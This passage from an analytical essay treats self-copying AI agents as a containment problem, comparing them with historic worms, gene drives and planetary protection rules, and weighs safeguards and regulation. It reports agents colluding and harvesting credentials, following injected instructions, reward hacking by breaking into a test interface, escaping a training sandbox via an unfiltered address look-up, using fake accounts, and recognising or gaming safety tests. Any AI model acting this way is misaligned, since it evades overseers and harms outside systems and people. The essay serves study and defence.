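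When R is above 1, growth is likely but not certain. At an R of 1.5, under the same assumption, the descendants of a single copy die out by chance about 42 per cent of the time. A developer who released one copy as a trial and saw its line die out would therefore have learned very little. Even three separate trials would all die out about 7 per cent of the time.

R depends on the surroundings as much as on the agent, because it is roughly the rate of copying multiplied by how long each copy survives. If a copy makes a new one every two days and owners take ten days to remove it, R is 5. If they take one day, R is 0.5. A newly published software flaw could push R above 1 overnight without any change to the agent.

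### An estimate from the Toronto worm

The Toronto experiment in a mock company network allows a rough estimate of growth per generation. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes a representative run in which one starting agent led to 27 compromised machines over five generations. If each generation had been R times the size of the one before, then R + R² + R³ + R⁴ + R⁵ = 27, which gives an R of about 1.6. The average run reached 20.4 machines in about five generations, which gives an R of about 1.5.

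These figures apply to little beyond that network. With only 33 machines, later copies ran short of targets, which lowers the estimate. The planted weaknesses and missing defences raise it, and so does the layout, which let every machine reach every other. The researchers call that layout a worst case, and dividing a network into sealed segments would leave each copy fewer machines to attack. The worm also grew steadily at first, whereas a constant R above 1 would have produced accelerating growth.

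The biggest gap is that the experiment could not measure how long a copy would survive against people trying to delete it. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, which is slow compared with ordinary worms that replay a fixed attack. Defenders who noticed it early might have kept R below 1, but the researchers expect the worm's successors to be faster.

### Morris and Welchia

The Morris worm of 1988 shows how a self-copying program can escape its author's control even when he has planned limits for it. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wanted to expose weak security on the early internet. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, he meant the worm to use little computing time and designed it to check whether a machine already had a copy before installing another.

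Morris worried that administrators would defeat the worm by making their machines falsely report that they already had a copy. He therefore programmed it to install itself anyway one time in seven, so a machine that received 70 further attempts would end up with about ten extra copies. He had badly underestimated how often copies would try the same machine, and machines slowed down or crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres.

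The worm's code differed slightly from the court's description. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) examined reconstructed versions and found that one copy in seven skipped the check and never again took part in removing duplicates. The copies that took part spent some time guessing passwords before exiting. Another mistake could make each copy infect another local machine every time it ran its main loop. Spafford judged the worm benign in intent because it neither damaged files nor sent data out; almost all the harm came from the excessive number of copies.

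Morris had also relied on a kind of expiry, because shutting down a machine killed the worm on it. But machines typically shut down once every week or two, and the worm overloaded them within hours. Recall failed as well. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the clogged network delayed the message until it was too late. Researchers at Berkeley had interim fixes less than 12 hours after the worm's discovery, but many sites had disconnected themselves as a precaution, which slowed the spread of the fixes.

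Welchia, which appeared in August 2003, had a more helpful purpose. It entered Windows computers through the same flaw as Blaster, a harmful worm from the week before. It then tried to delete Blaster and install Microsoft's patch (Bekker, 2003, *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*). But it also made systems unstable, and Naraine (2003), in *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, described it as a nightmare for administrators who were still cleaning up Blaster.

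Whoever writes the first "good" worm can't control the versions that follow. A copycat soon appeared, and a later variant, described in DShield's *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML*, broke in through two additional flaws and removed files left by a different worm. In *Blaster 'Fixer' Worm Sprouts New Versions*, a specialist told Internet News that a patch could cause "all sorts of problems" if the administrator didn't know about it. An administrator may have delayed the patch deliberately, for example because it breaks other software.

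Welchia's expiry date eventually worked. In *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, a post to a mailing list for network operators, Van Dussen (2004) estimated that people had cleaned only 20 to 30 per cent of infected machines by January 2004. The rest appeared to clear when they restarted after 1 January and the worm deleted itself. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that a built-in expiry date can clear machines that people fail to clean. However, the expiry took more than four months to take effect, during which the worm kept disrupting networks.

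### Staged release in biology

Neither worm went through a trial before release. Biologists are stricter about releasing living things that might spread. The European Union's directive on genetically modified organisms calls for a "step by step" approach, in which developers reduce containment and increase the scale of release only if the earlier steps look safe for people and the environment. A modified organism must also undergo field tests in the kinds of ecosystem it could affect before anyone sells it.

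This approach assumes that developers can end each step. They can dig up a trial plot of modified maize and wait before planting a larger one. A gene drive is much harder to stop because it biases inheritance so that nearly all of an animal's offspring receive the altered gene, instead of the usual half or so. The gene can therefore spread through a wild population from a small release, even if it makes the animals slightly less fit.

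James, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool*, considered how to test gene drive mosquitoes against malaria in Africa. They started from World Health Organization guidance with four phases: laboratory work, small confined field trials, open trials of increasing size, and routine use with continued monitoring. *The Promise and Challenge of Genetic Biocontrol Approaches for Malaria Elimination* adds that the guidance requires a full risk assessment and approval from the appropriate stakeholders before each new phase.

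James and colleagues treat the end of confined laboratory testing as a major decision point for gene drives that need only a small release to establish themselves. *Driving down malaria transmission with engineered gene drives*, a 2022 review, explains that separate phases of testing may be impossible after that, because the first field release could keep spreading. It also recommends extra precautions when the laboratory is somewhere the mosquitoes could survive outdoors. As of 2022, nobody had studied an engineered gene drive organism in the open.

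A self-copying agent with an R above 1 would pose the same problem. An open trial of something that can grow by itself can't be kept small, so the developer would have to determine in confinement whether the agent is safe to release. If R is below 1, releasing the agent in steps makes sense again, because each release should die out and leave time to examine the results.

Confirming that R is below 1 takes a fairly large trial. If the copies in a trial averaged 0.9 successors each, it would take roughly 250 copies to show with 95 per cent confidence that R was below 1. That result would apply only to networks like the one in the trial. The Toronto researchers recommend that independent reviewers examine the containment plan for this kind of research separately from its science, with minimum requirements for isolation, monitoring and a way to shut everything down.

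Some gene drives are designed to stop spreading. In a "daisy-chain" drive, one genetic element drives a second, which drives a third, but nothing drives the first. The first element gradually disappears from the population, then the second, and the spread stops. The software equivalent would be an agent that gives each copy a smaller allowance of further copies than it had itself. The designers of daisy-chain drives warned that a stray genetic exchange could close the chain into a self-sustaining loop. An agent's allowance could fail in a similar way if one copy lost the instruction to count.

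### The case for defensive agents

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses the Toronto worm in *Import AI 467*, an August 2026 issue of his newsletter. He expects the internet to become an ecology of attacking and defending agents, and suggests that people may need to release agents that act as "white blood cells" against hostile ones. He does not say whether these agents would copy themselves.

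The argument for letting defensive agents copy themselves is that they could act quickly and without the owner's help. If a hostile agent spreads through machines that nobody maintains, a patch that depends on the owner may never be installed, but a defender that spread by the same routes could reach all of them. Van Dussen's estimate for Welchia suggests that such machines are common, and today's cheap TV boxes probably get even less care than office computers did in 2003.

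Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examined two versions of this idea for a catastrophe in which a dangerous AI had already spread around the world. "Digital vermin" would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. "Hunter/killer AI" would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Vermeer thought these tools relatively more likely to work than shutting down the internet or disabling electronics with nuclear explosions in space, but called them highly speculative.

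His main worry was that control and effectiveness might be incompatible. Limits could cause a hunter to lose to an opponent that has none, but without them the hunter could become the next problem. The hunter would have one advantage, since its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find machines wherever it could. That advantage also weakens the case for self-copying, because a defender with plenty of legitimate computing power can send out patches without copying itself onto the machines it protects.

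The first argument for prohibition concerns consent. The Second Circuit upheld Morris's conviction because it read the law as requiring intent to gain unauthorised access, but not intent to cause damage. On that reading, good intentions would not have protected Welchia's author either. In practice, a defender that breaks into machines also looks just like an attacker to the people monitoring them, and a legal exception for helpful worms would give criminals a ready excuse.

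The benefits are also much less clear than they are for gene drives. James and colleagues could point to an estimated 445,000 malaria deaths in 2016 and stalling progress despite heavy use of existing tools. Nobody has shown a comparable need for self-copying agents. Companies can already send updates to most machines whose owners accept them. Self-copying would be most useful on machines whose owners have not agreed or cannot be found, which is where permission is hardest to justify. An exception for an emergency like the one Vermeer describes might be reasonable, but a government would have to agree on it beforehand, because he found that improvised action by one country would be risky and probably insufficient.

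That leaves a narrower use, in which an organisation lets an agent copy itself across the organisation's own machines to find and fix weaknesses. The Toronto researchers suggest adapting their worm for patching, which could work this way. The organisation would consent for every machine, much as class 4 in the illustrative table of deployment classes requires the consent of a target's owner.

### An early worm with permission

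Engineers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center tried something like this around 1980. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes their worms, which did useful work on more than 100 networked computers while the users were away. A worm could only request that an idle machine load it, because nothing on the network could force a machine to restart. To reassure their colleagues, the engineers left out any code that could write to a local disk. Each piece of a worm also carried the number of machines the whole worm should occupy.

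One night the engineers left a small worm running, and the next morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. They suspected that a copy had been corrupted while moving between machines. Each new machine loaded the faulty program and crashed, so the worm never reached its full size and kept searching for more machines. Some of the machines were in locked rooms. The engineers broadcast a built-in stop signal over the network, which halted every copy but left about 100 crashed computers around the building.

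The engineers then added a separate program that monitored the network and could shut down any worm that grew too large. After the initial tests, the worms ran without trouble until the engineers stopped them. One ran for more than a month. This is encouraging, but those worms could not reason about obstacles or break into anything.

### Would the safeguards last?

**Copy limits.** Shoch and Hupp's experience shows why copies should not do their own counting. If someone cut the network between the two pieces of a worm, each would treat the other as dead and recruit a replacement, leaving four pieces when the connection returned. A fixed limit on descendants avoids this mistake. If each copy may make two more and copying stops after three generations, the total cannot exceed 15, including the original.

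Any such limit has to survive copying. If 1 copy in 10,000 lost its limit by accident, the chance of at least one unlimited copy after 10,000 copies would be about 63 per cent. Software has an advantage over biology because a host can check a digital signature and refuse to run a copy that differs from the original. Deliberate changes are more dangerous than accidents. An agent that rewrites its own code, as the Toronto worm sometimes did, might remove its limit, and that copy would leave more descendants than one that kept it. The limit therefore has to be enforced from outside the agent, for example by a server that issues a new key for every copy, and even then it holds only on machines that check for the key.

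Giving each copy a maximum age ends the population only if copies make fewer than one successor each, on average, before they expire. With a one-day lifetime, that means fewer than one successor a day. A fixed expiry date shared by all copies, like the Welchia worm's, would end the population however many successors each copy made, but only if every copy kept the date and every machine's clock was correct. An agent able to edit its own code could remove the date, and so could anyone who captured a copy.

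**Consenting hosts.** This condition works best against copying errors, because even a corrupted copy has to request entry. It also limits the number of copies to the number of machines that have agreed to host one. Adaptation is a more serious threat. The Xerox machines could refuse a worm because it had no way to force them, but an agent that is good at finding security flaws may not need permission. A developer could leave out the hacking tools, but a strong model can write its own, and a defensive agent needs much of the same skill.

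**A tested recall.** A stop signal has to reach copies on machines that are switched off, disconnected or overloaded, and Morris's message shows the danger of sending it over the network that the worm is clogging. How complete the recall must be depends on R. Suppose there are 10,000 copies and the signal stops 99 per cent of them. With an R of 0.5, the remaining 100 would produce about 100 more before dying out. With an R of 1.5, they would grow back to 10,000 in 11 or 12 generations.

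The most dependable way to recall the agent would be to keep its model on the developer's servers, so that the copies contain only the surrounding program. The developer could then stop all the copies, including any that had not received the recall signal or had deleted their expiry date, by refusing to answer their requests. This would fail if a copy could switch to another model, such as the open-weight ones that agents installed in Palisade's experiments, so the developer would have to test the recall while the agent has access to such models.

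A third party could defeat any of these safeguards by building a new version without them. Signatures would keep that version off machines that check them, but not off other machines. An enemy may also learn to send stop signals. Vermeer considered a built-in kill switch ideal for digital vermin but perhaps optional, since the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. Morris similarly feared that administrators would fake the reply that restrained his worm, so he had the worm ignore one reply in seven. A signed stop command, which only the holder of a secret key can issue, would be a better solution, provided that nobody steals the key and the agent leaves the check in place.

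## What is the equivalent of back-contamination for an AI agent?

The safeguards on a self-copying agent, such as expiry dates and stop signals, have to work after the agent has left its developer. COSPAR's rules for returned samples apply earlier, while the material is still in its container. These rules could apply to agents in two ways. An agent may come back from the internet carrying something that harms its owner's systems. Or releasing the agent may itself be the equivalent of bringing a dangerous sample to Earth, because the internet, like Earth, is inhabited and people depend on it.

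### What an agent can bring home

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text. If an email contains the sentence "forward this mailbox to the following address", the model has to recognize that the sentence came from the email and not from its user. Planting such a sentence is called prompt injection. An agent that follows the planted instruction does the damage with its own permissions, so the attacker needs no password.

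In the Hugging Face attack, the instructions came from other agents. OpenAI identified four patterns that led to the attack, one of which was agents adopting goals from one another. Some agents stopped their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the group. One agent took a "GO" message from an agent it didn't know as permission to resume its attack.

Training seems to affect how easily this happens. In Anthropic's simulation of the attack, only a version trained to cheat joined in. That was one simplified scenario, so it is weak evidence of how an agent would respond to a web page written to deceive it. OpenAI is building training tasks that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

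Contamination lasts longer if it reaches an agent's memory. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and a malicious note can influence every later session that reads it. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication often began when an agent saved a reminder to itself in an outside system. Other agents found the reminder and used the same place to collaborate. In a more dangerous case, which Axios reports from a separate test, another internal model found material for a signing key left by earlier agents and used it to give itself a new administrator's credential.

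In Zhou and Freeman's worm experiment, notes from earlier copies made small models much more successful at one step. Those notes were meant to help, and the experiment did not test whether hostile notes would be as influential.

Training is the most lasting route for back-contamination. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, including cheating if it scores well. OpenAI describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package. The agent broke into the original through a flaw in the testing interface, copied the package and received a high reward. Complex cheating of this kind and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common during one of the training runs used to produce the model that led the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI thinks the rewarded cheating may have contributed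 to the attack, but has not shown how much.

On 20 September, an agent again brought outside material into a training run. 罗 (2026) recounts in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, a Chinese newspaper analysis, that the agent had to identify an article's author. When ordinary searches failed, it found a gap in the filtering of internet address look-ups, used it to question a public chatbot, and received the answers inside its sandbox. It first tested the channel by asking for the capital of France. If the scoring had rewarded an answer obtained this way, the training would have taught the model to use the method again.

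COSPAR's policy is to contain or sterilise risky material, and developers can do something similar with text. One agent reads the web but cannot act. It passes only a price, a date or some other value in a fixed format to a second agent that can act. The value may be wrong, but it cannot contain an instruction. This doesn't work when the second agent needs the text itself, for example to answer a letter.

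COSPAR's sixth question, whether equivalent material already reaches Earth naturally, is less helpful here. Text that a person would ignore, or could not see on the page, may work as a command to an agent. The fact that a company's staff already read the same web pages and emails without harm therefore doesn't show that an agent can.

### Release as a return to Earth

On the second reading, the agent is the sample and its developer's sandbox is the container. This reading fits the internet better than the rules for Mars landers do, because people depend on the systems that a leak could damage.

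Agents have already reached such systems. According to 罗, OpenAI had identified about 24 cases of agent misbehaviour by the middle of September and notified dozens of outside organisations. In June, one of its agents gained unauthorised access to a system connected with Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI told the Australian government in September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the timing and manner of the notice unacceptable.

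The comparison is weaker when it comes to usefulness. A purchasing agent has to leave its sandbox to buy anything, whereas scientists can learn most of what they want from a Martian rock without taking it out of the laboratory.

### Containment and the chain of contact

COSPAR requires containment before anyone has seen a sign of danger, whereas AI developers tightened their containment in 2026 after agents had reached outsiders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* states that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the barriers. AISI made a similar change. Anthropic notes that leaving internet access on during cybersecurity tests was the institute's standard practice at the time of the July incident but no longer is.

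An agent without a live connection cannot send anything out, but it can still use stored web pages and software, as the Toronto worm did. A stored page can contain a planted instruction, so removing live access breaks the chain of contact only from the agent to the outside.

The chain is also hard to break after an incident. An equivalent for agents of COSPAR's rule on hardware exposed to a single particle would cover every file, password and note from a contaminated run, along with any training data that came from it. When OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, it left the model in use. After the attack, the company quarantined the model's weights, a more thorough response because training may have built the habit of cheating into them.

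OpenAI has also redesigned its networks so that breaking into one system should not by itself give an agent access to the internet or to other internal networks. If the new controls work, they would pass the one-barrier test for deployment classes.

### Stopping and abandoning

In August OpenAI set a time limit for responding to the most severe alerts. Staff were to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes of being called that the alert was false. In the September escape, monitoring caught the agent within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and staff were unsure whether to pause. Someone stopped the run by hand only after two and a half hours. Monitoring had not properly flagged earlier attempts to use the same route, and the system that watched for unusual address look-ups did not cover that training environment.

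TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) connects OpenAI's second pause to this escape. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*.

This is a great improvement on two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. If monitoring again took 15 minutes to notice an escape, and staff used the full 30 minutes to check the alert, the agent would have about 46 minutes before it was halted. A halt order also cannot recall a message the agent has already sent.

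COSPAR requires more than a pause. A team that merely suspects its container has failed must abandon the sample if it cannot sterilise it. An OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access in late May, so a rule triggered by suspected containment failure might have stopped the work nearly two months before the company began ending the tests in July.

OpenAI responded with holds, which it can reverse. In September it also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's policy for models at its Critical level is also a hold. It promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards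 (quoted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, Fortune, 2026).

A suspect model is worth keeping because investigators need it to find out what went wrong, and its stored weights do nothing until someone runs them. But someone could steal the weights, which is not a risk with a sample left in deep space. A developer with an expensive model on hold also has a motive to decide that it is safe.

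### Hazard testing when the agent may notice

COSPAR allows no part of a risky sample to be distributed until it has been tested or sterilised. Most AI developers test their models before release, but outside testing is optional. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model without giving it to the institute, the first time it had done so.

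The tests must also take place inside containment. AISI's July test had live internet access, which made it closer to opening a Martian sample outdoors to find out whether it causes illness. AISI (2026) has since concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

An AI model might behave differently when someone examines it, a problem that planetary scientists don't face with rocks and that better containment does not solve. In a UK government test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models.

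A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving better as a result. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a figure from Anthropic that comes closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

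Suppose, as a worst case, that a model suspects a test in 96 per cent of test runs and behaves perfectly in all of them. Only the other 4 per cent show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Normally, 30,000 clean runs would put the failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but here only 1,200 of them count, so the upper bound rises to 1 in 400. Bringing it back down to 1 in 10,000 would take 750,000 clean runs.

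That calculation gives the failure rate when the model does not suspect a test. If the model were just as suspicious during ordinary work, it would behave just as well there, and the tests would be representative. How representative they are therefore depends on how much more often the model suspects a test during testing than during use. That difference is hard to measure because measuring it is also a kind of test.

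Test awareness can also make a model look worse. In replays of the July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in models from other companies, and recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes that nothing is real. This is sensible, because a model that can wrongly convince itself of that during a test can presumably do so in real use.

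XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better in the replays because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. Until someone can separate the two explanations, good behaviour in the replays deserves less weight, and a regulator should not relax containment on the basis of it.

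One way around the problem is to test the safeguards as well as the model. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved during internal use, with a new monitoring system in place. The system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. One of the missed actions was a failed attempt to get into other employees' computing environments. A containment standard should count that attempt even if it did little harm.

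*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### What should "uncertain" mean?

When scientists answer "uncertain" to all six of COSPAR's questions about a small body or an Icy World, samples from it stay contained. Applied literally to agents, this rule would keep every new model in its sandbox until tests showed it was harmless.

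Such a rule could block useful agents indefinitely. The Mars sample team concluded that no practical series of tests could completely rule out alien microbes, and a model that may recognise its tests is even harder to clear. Delay is also a bigger problem for AI models than for Martian rocks, which will be just as interesting in ten years. A model may be out of date within one year, and its replacement will need its own tests. Testers are already struggling to keep up with the pace of development and the cost of computing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

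Holding back one company's agent may not keep similar agents off the internet either. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to match its own models' abilities soon. This argument is the equivalent of COSPAR's sixth question. It has some force for an agent that resembles those already in use, but none for the first model to reach a new level of ability. Every developer in a race could also use it to excuse the next release.

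The holds of 2026 ended fairly quickly because AISI and OpenAI only had to repair the barriers around the models, not prove that the models were harmless. In August AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of its test design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October, about eight weeks after the incident report, that most of its testing could resume. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that after its earlier pause, the company kept many jobs on hold until it could move them to more secure environments, starting with safety research.

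Those holds ended with a return to work inside a laboratory, which is easier to justify than a release. But a similar condition could apply to released agents. "Uncertain" would then mean that an agent may work only where barriers outside the model would limit the harm if it behaved badly. An agent that can reach only a short list of websites and spend at most $50 could qualify even if no one knows what it would do with more freedom. Because monitoring is becoming less reliable, the agent's operator should rely mainly on limited permissions and isolation.

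This would still rule out some valuable uses. A highly skilled agent that needs unrestricted internet access might stay contained for years, and its developer could fairly complain if it turned out to be harmless. The case for waiting is strongest for open weights, because a developer cannot recall or contain them once they are released.

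## Who could make deployment classes binding?

A rule that confines agents whose risks are uncertain behind external barriers works only if someone can enforce it. COSPAR has no inspectors and can't fine anyone, yet space agencies generally follow its planetary protection policy.

### How agencies adopt a voluntary policy

Stoll (2026), in *2025 ESF MSR study*, explains how COSPAR's planetary protection policy becomes binding at ESA. The chain starts with the Outer Space Treaty, followed by COSPAR's policy, ESA's own policy and a European engineering standard, and ends with requirements tailored to each project. COSPAR's policy uses "should", but ESA's reads "ESA missions shall comply with the COSPAR guidelines". Hedman, Coustenis and colleagues (2026), in *The COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection and the COSPAR Policy*, describe the guidelines as globally supported.

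Reporting adds some pressure. COSPAR asks mission teams to share their plan before launch, their procedures and calculations within six months of launch, and a list of places they may have contaminated within a year of the mission's end. It puts the reports in an open repository, where other scientists can check them, but a team that sends nothing faces no penalty.

An agency that adopts the policy can also rewrite its own version. NASA's requirements for robotic missions carried an expiry date of 24 September 2026 (Benardini, Lalime and Spry, 2026, *Office of Planetary Protection Update*). Five days later, a directive from NASA administrator Jared Isaacman became public. According to a Hebrew news report, *לקראת משימות מאוישות* (בליזובסקי, 2026), it would replace detailed limits on microbes with a limit on modelled risk, initially no more than 1 in 10,000 per mission. Missions that search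 for life would keep the existing requirements. On the day the directive became public, COSPAR's panel endorsed a proposed update to its Mars policy (Cowing, 2026, *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*). The two changes may prove compatible, but NASA did not have to wait for COSPAR.

### Tardigrades on the Moon

The treaty requires governments to authorise and supervise private missions, and the Beresheet lander shows how that oversight can fail. SpaceIL, an Israeli non-profit, launched Beresheet from the United States in February 2019, and it crashed on the Moon that April. In August Nova Spivack, head of the Arch Mission Foundation, revealed that the cultural archive his foundation had put on board contained tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive a vacuum while dormant. He had told neither SpaceIL nor the company that built the lander. The Space Review's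 *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 1)* quotes an interview in which he said: "So we just decided to take the risk."

COSPAR's rules did apply to the lander indirectly, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, had included them in its payload review. SpaceIL applied for that review in February 2018 and received the FAA's determination in July. But the review relied on what SpaceIL knew and declared. The FAA's standard questions cover a payload's size, orbit, operations, and hazardous or radioactive materials, but not living organisms.

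The breach probably did little harm. The rules required only documentation for a Moon lander, and tardigrades cannot grow there. The Space Review says that someone could argue the cargo complied with the rules, but that the regulator has to make that judgement.

It is also unclear whether the FAA could have refused. *No Tardigrades Here*, a post on the space law blog Ground Based Space Matters, points out that the agency may stop a launch to protect public safety, property, national security or foreign policy, but Congress told it in 1997 not to regulate what happens between launch and re-entry. The post also argues that the treaty's ban on harmful contamination binds governments, and would bind companies only if Congress passed a law applying it to them.

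Penalties can also be too small to matter. In 2018 the American company Swarm launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the US communications regulator had refused it a licence. The regulator fined Swarm $900,000, less than 4 per cent of the $25 million the company raised from investors a few weeks later, partly because it had the satellites in orbit.

An agent's operator could easily be in SpaceIL's position. A company may build an agent from another firm's model, several outside tools and a package of instructions downloaded from a public library. If it applied for a permit, it could declare only the contents it knew of. A permit system would therefore need to include inspections and require suppliers themselves to disclose what they had put in.

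### The American gap

The United States has still not decided who supervises private missions beyond Earth orbit. In 2018 SpaceX sent a car into an orbit that crosses that of Mars, after what the National Academies described as formal but limited consultations with the FAA and NASA. *Towards the Development of a National Planetary Protection Policy* (Locke, Cavanaugh and colleagues, 2019), a review for the White House, found that NASA had no legal mandate to make companies follow its policy. Some company representatives told the reviewers that the policy did not apply to them and should not.

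The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) proposes an optional certificate for companies planning new activities such as mining the Moon. The department would have to decide within 120 days, or 180 if agencies disagreed, and approve the mission unless one of four grounds for refusal applied. An objecting agency would have to show that the risk was "specific and compelling" and that nothing less restrictive would deal with it. Supervision after approval could consist of the company's periodic attestations of compliance, which SpaceIL could have signed in good faith.

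The proposal never mentions planetary protection, although the State Department could add conditions to meet international obligations. By November 2026 the Office of Space Commerce had chosen four pilot participants and published a draft application form, according to its *Space Commerce Certification*. TechFreedom (2026), a policy group, likes much of the proposal's substance but argues that Congress never gave the Commerce Department this authority. Swope (2026), in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, warns that the certificate may increase companies' uncertainty.

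A presumption of approval reverses COSPAR's approach to returned samples, which requires containment in cases judged "uncertain". It might suit the lighter deployment classes for agents, but in the strictest class it would put the burden of proof on whoever knows least about the agent.

### Is planetary protection expensive?

Companies will resist binding rules more if compliance costs a lot. In *Testing the hypothesis* (2026), Silvio Sinibaldi, ESA's planetary protection officer, examined the common complaint that planetary protection is expensive. The paper uses project records and interviews with mission teams to estimate spending on staff, facilities, design changes and supplies.

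Missions in Categories I and II needed no dedicated staff or facilities for planetary protection. For JUICE, the mission to Jupiter's icy moons, planetary protection cost well below 1 per cent of the total, partly because the spacecraft needed most of the same protection to survive the radiation. For Mars landers, the share was up to about 5 per cent, and more than half of that went on facilities and new methods. For Beagle 2, Europe's first Mars lander, it may have been 10 to 15 per cent, and its cleanroom was too small for the next rover.

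Sinibaldi helps to run the programme he assessed, and outsiders cannot check his percentages because ESA's contracts prevented him from publishing absolute costs. Locke and colleagues heard figures of 3 to 14 per cent for Mars missions, and one company put its own at up to 40 per cent. Critics told them that the lost science mattered more than the money, for example when a team chose a less interesting landing site to avoid the cleaning requirements. Spending figures do not include that loss. Even so, ESA's figures make it hard to believe that the direct expense alone stops many missions.

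Agent classes could follow a similar cost pattern, with light classes almost free and strict ones expensive to set up. Small developers would have the most trouble paying start-up costs and might need shared test facilities. Some costs would also recur, because live monitoring uses computing power every time an agent runs, whereas a cleanroom can serve several missions.

### Looking for a launch pad

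Planetary protection is easier to enforce because rockets are hard to hide. A few hundred a year reach orbit, from a small number of known sites, after months of preparation. Even an operator that doesn't care about contaminating Mars needs a government's permission to launch. But someone with an open-weight model and a rented chip can start an agent in minutes, and a thousand more the same afternoon, without telling anyone.

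The model's developer is the closest equivalent to a launch pad. Few companies can train the most capable models, and those that keep the weights can test a model, log its actions and cut it off. But a licence for public release would have come too late for the incidents of 2026, which happened during the companies' own training and tests. Developers would need approval before first connecting a capable model to anything outside its sandbox. That approval would still not cover the tools that customers add later.

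Cloud providers, which rent out data-centre chips, could check who their customers are and stop suspicious work. These checks would catch a careless company or a criminal who needed thousands of chips. They would probably not catch the 27-billion-parameter model in Palisade's experiment, which ran on a single chip and would look like any other small customer's work. They also would not cover a company's own machines or hijacked TV boxes. During the Hugging Face attack, agents took over part of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, so a check on the account holder would have found an innocent business. A provider could learn more by inspecting what its customers run, but many customers rent computers on the understanding that nobody will inspect their work.

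Identity checks would work more like number plates. Each agent would carry a signed credential naming its operator and class, and websites could block any agent without one. The credentials would help most after an accident. A label added by OpenAI's gateway might have prevented the week-long delay between Hugging Face cutting off the intruders and OpenAI recognising them as its own, if the agents' traffic went through the gateway. An agent trying to avoid the check could pose as a person, as Mythos 5 did with its fake accounts, or use a stolen credential. Websites might then ask human visitors to prove they are human, which would reduce their privacy.

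Finally, the owners of sensitive systems can protect them directly. A bank can delay large transfers, and a software registry can hold each new package for a day while it checks for malicious code. Planetary protection has no equivalent, because nobody can install defenses on Europa. This checkpoint is the only one of the four that works regardless of who built the agent or where it runs, so it matters most against open-weight models and deliberate attacks. But it makes potential victims responsible for their own defense, and some of them have no security staff and may never notice an intruder. It also leaves out neglected machines, where a self-copying agent would be most likely to settle.

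Regulators would need at least two of these checkpoints. Checks on developers are the best way to prevent accidents with the strongest models, and checks at sensitive systems are the best way to limit the harm from everything else. Cloud and identity checks would mostly help investigators trace an agent after an incident.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, it no longer controls who uses the model. A carmaker can recall faulty cars because it knows roughly who owns them and can repair them. If 100,000 people have downloaded a set of weights and 99.9 per cent comply with the developer's request to delete them, 100 people still have copies and can make more. The developer can't correct those copies either. If someone finds a way to strip out the model's safeguards, the developer can only put the fix in the next version.

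Partial recall is still possible. Download sites can take the file down and cloud companies can refuse to run it, which would stop most casual users. These measures would do little to stop a determined user and nothing to stop a copy already spreading by itself.

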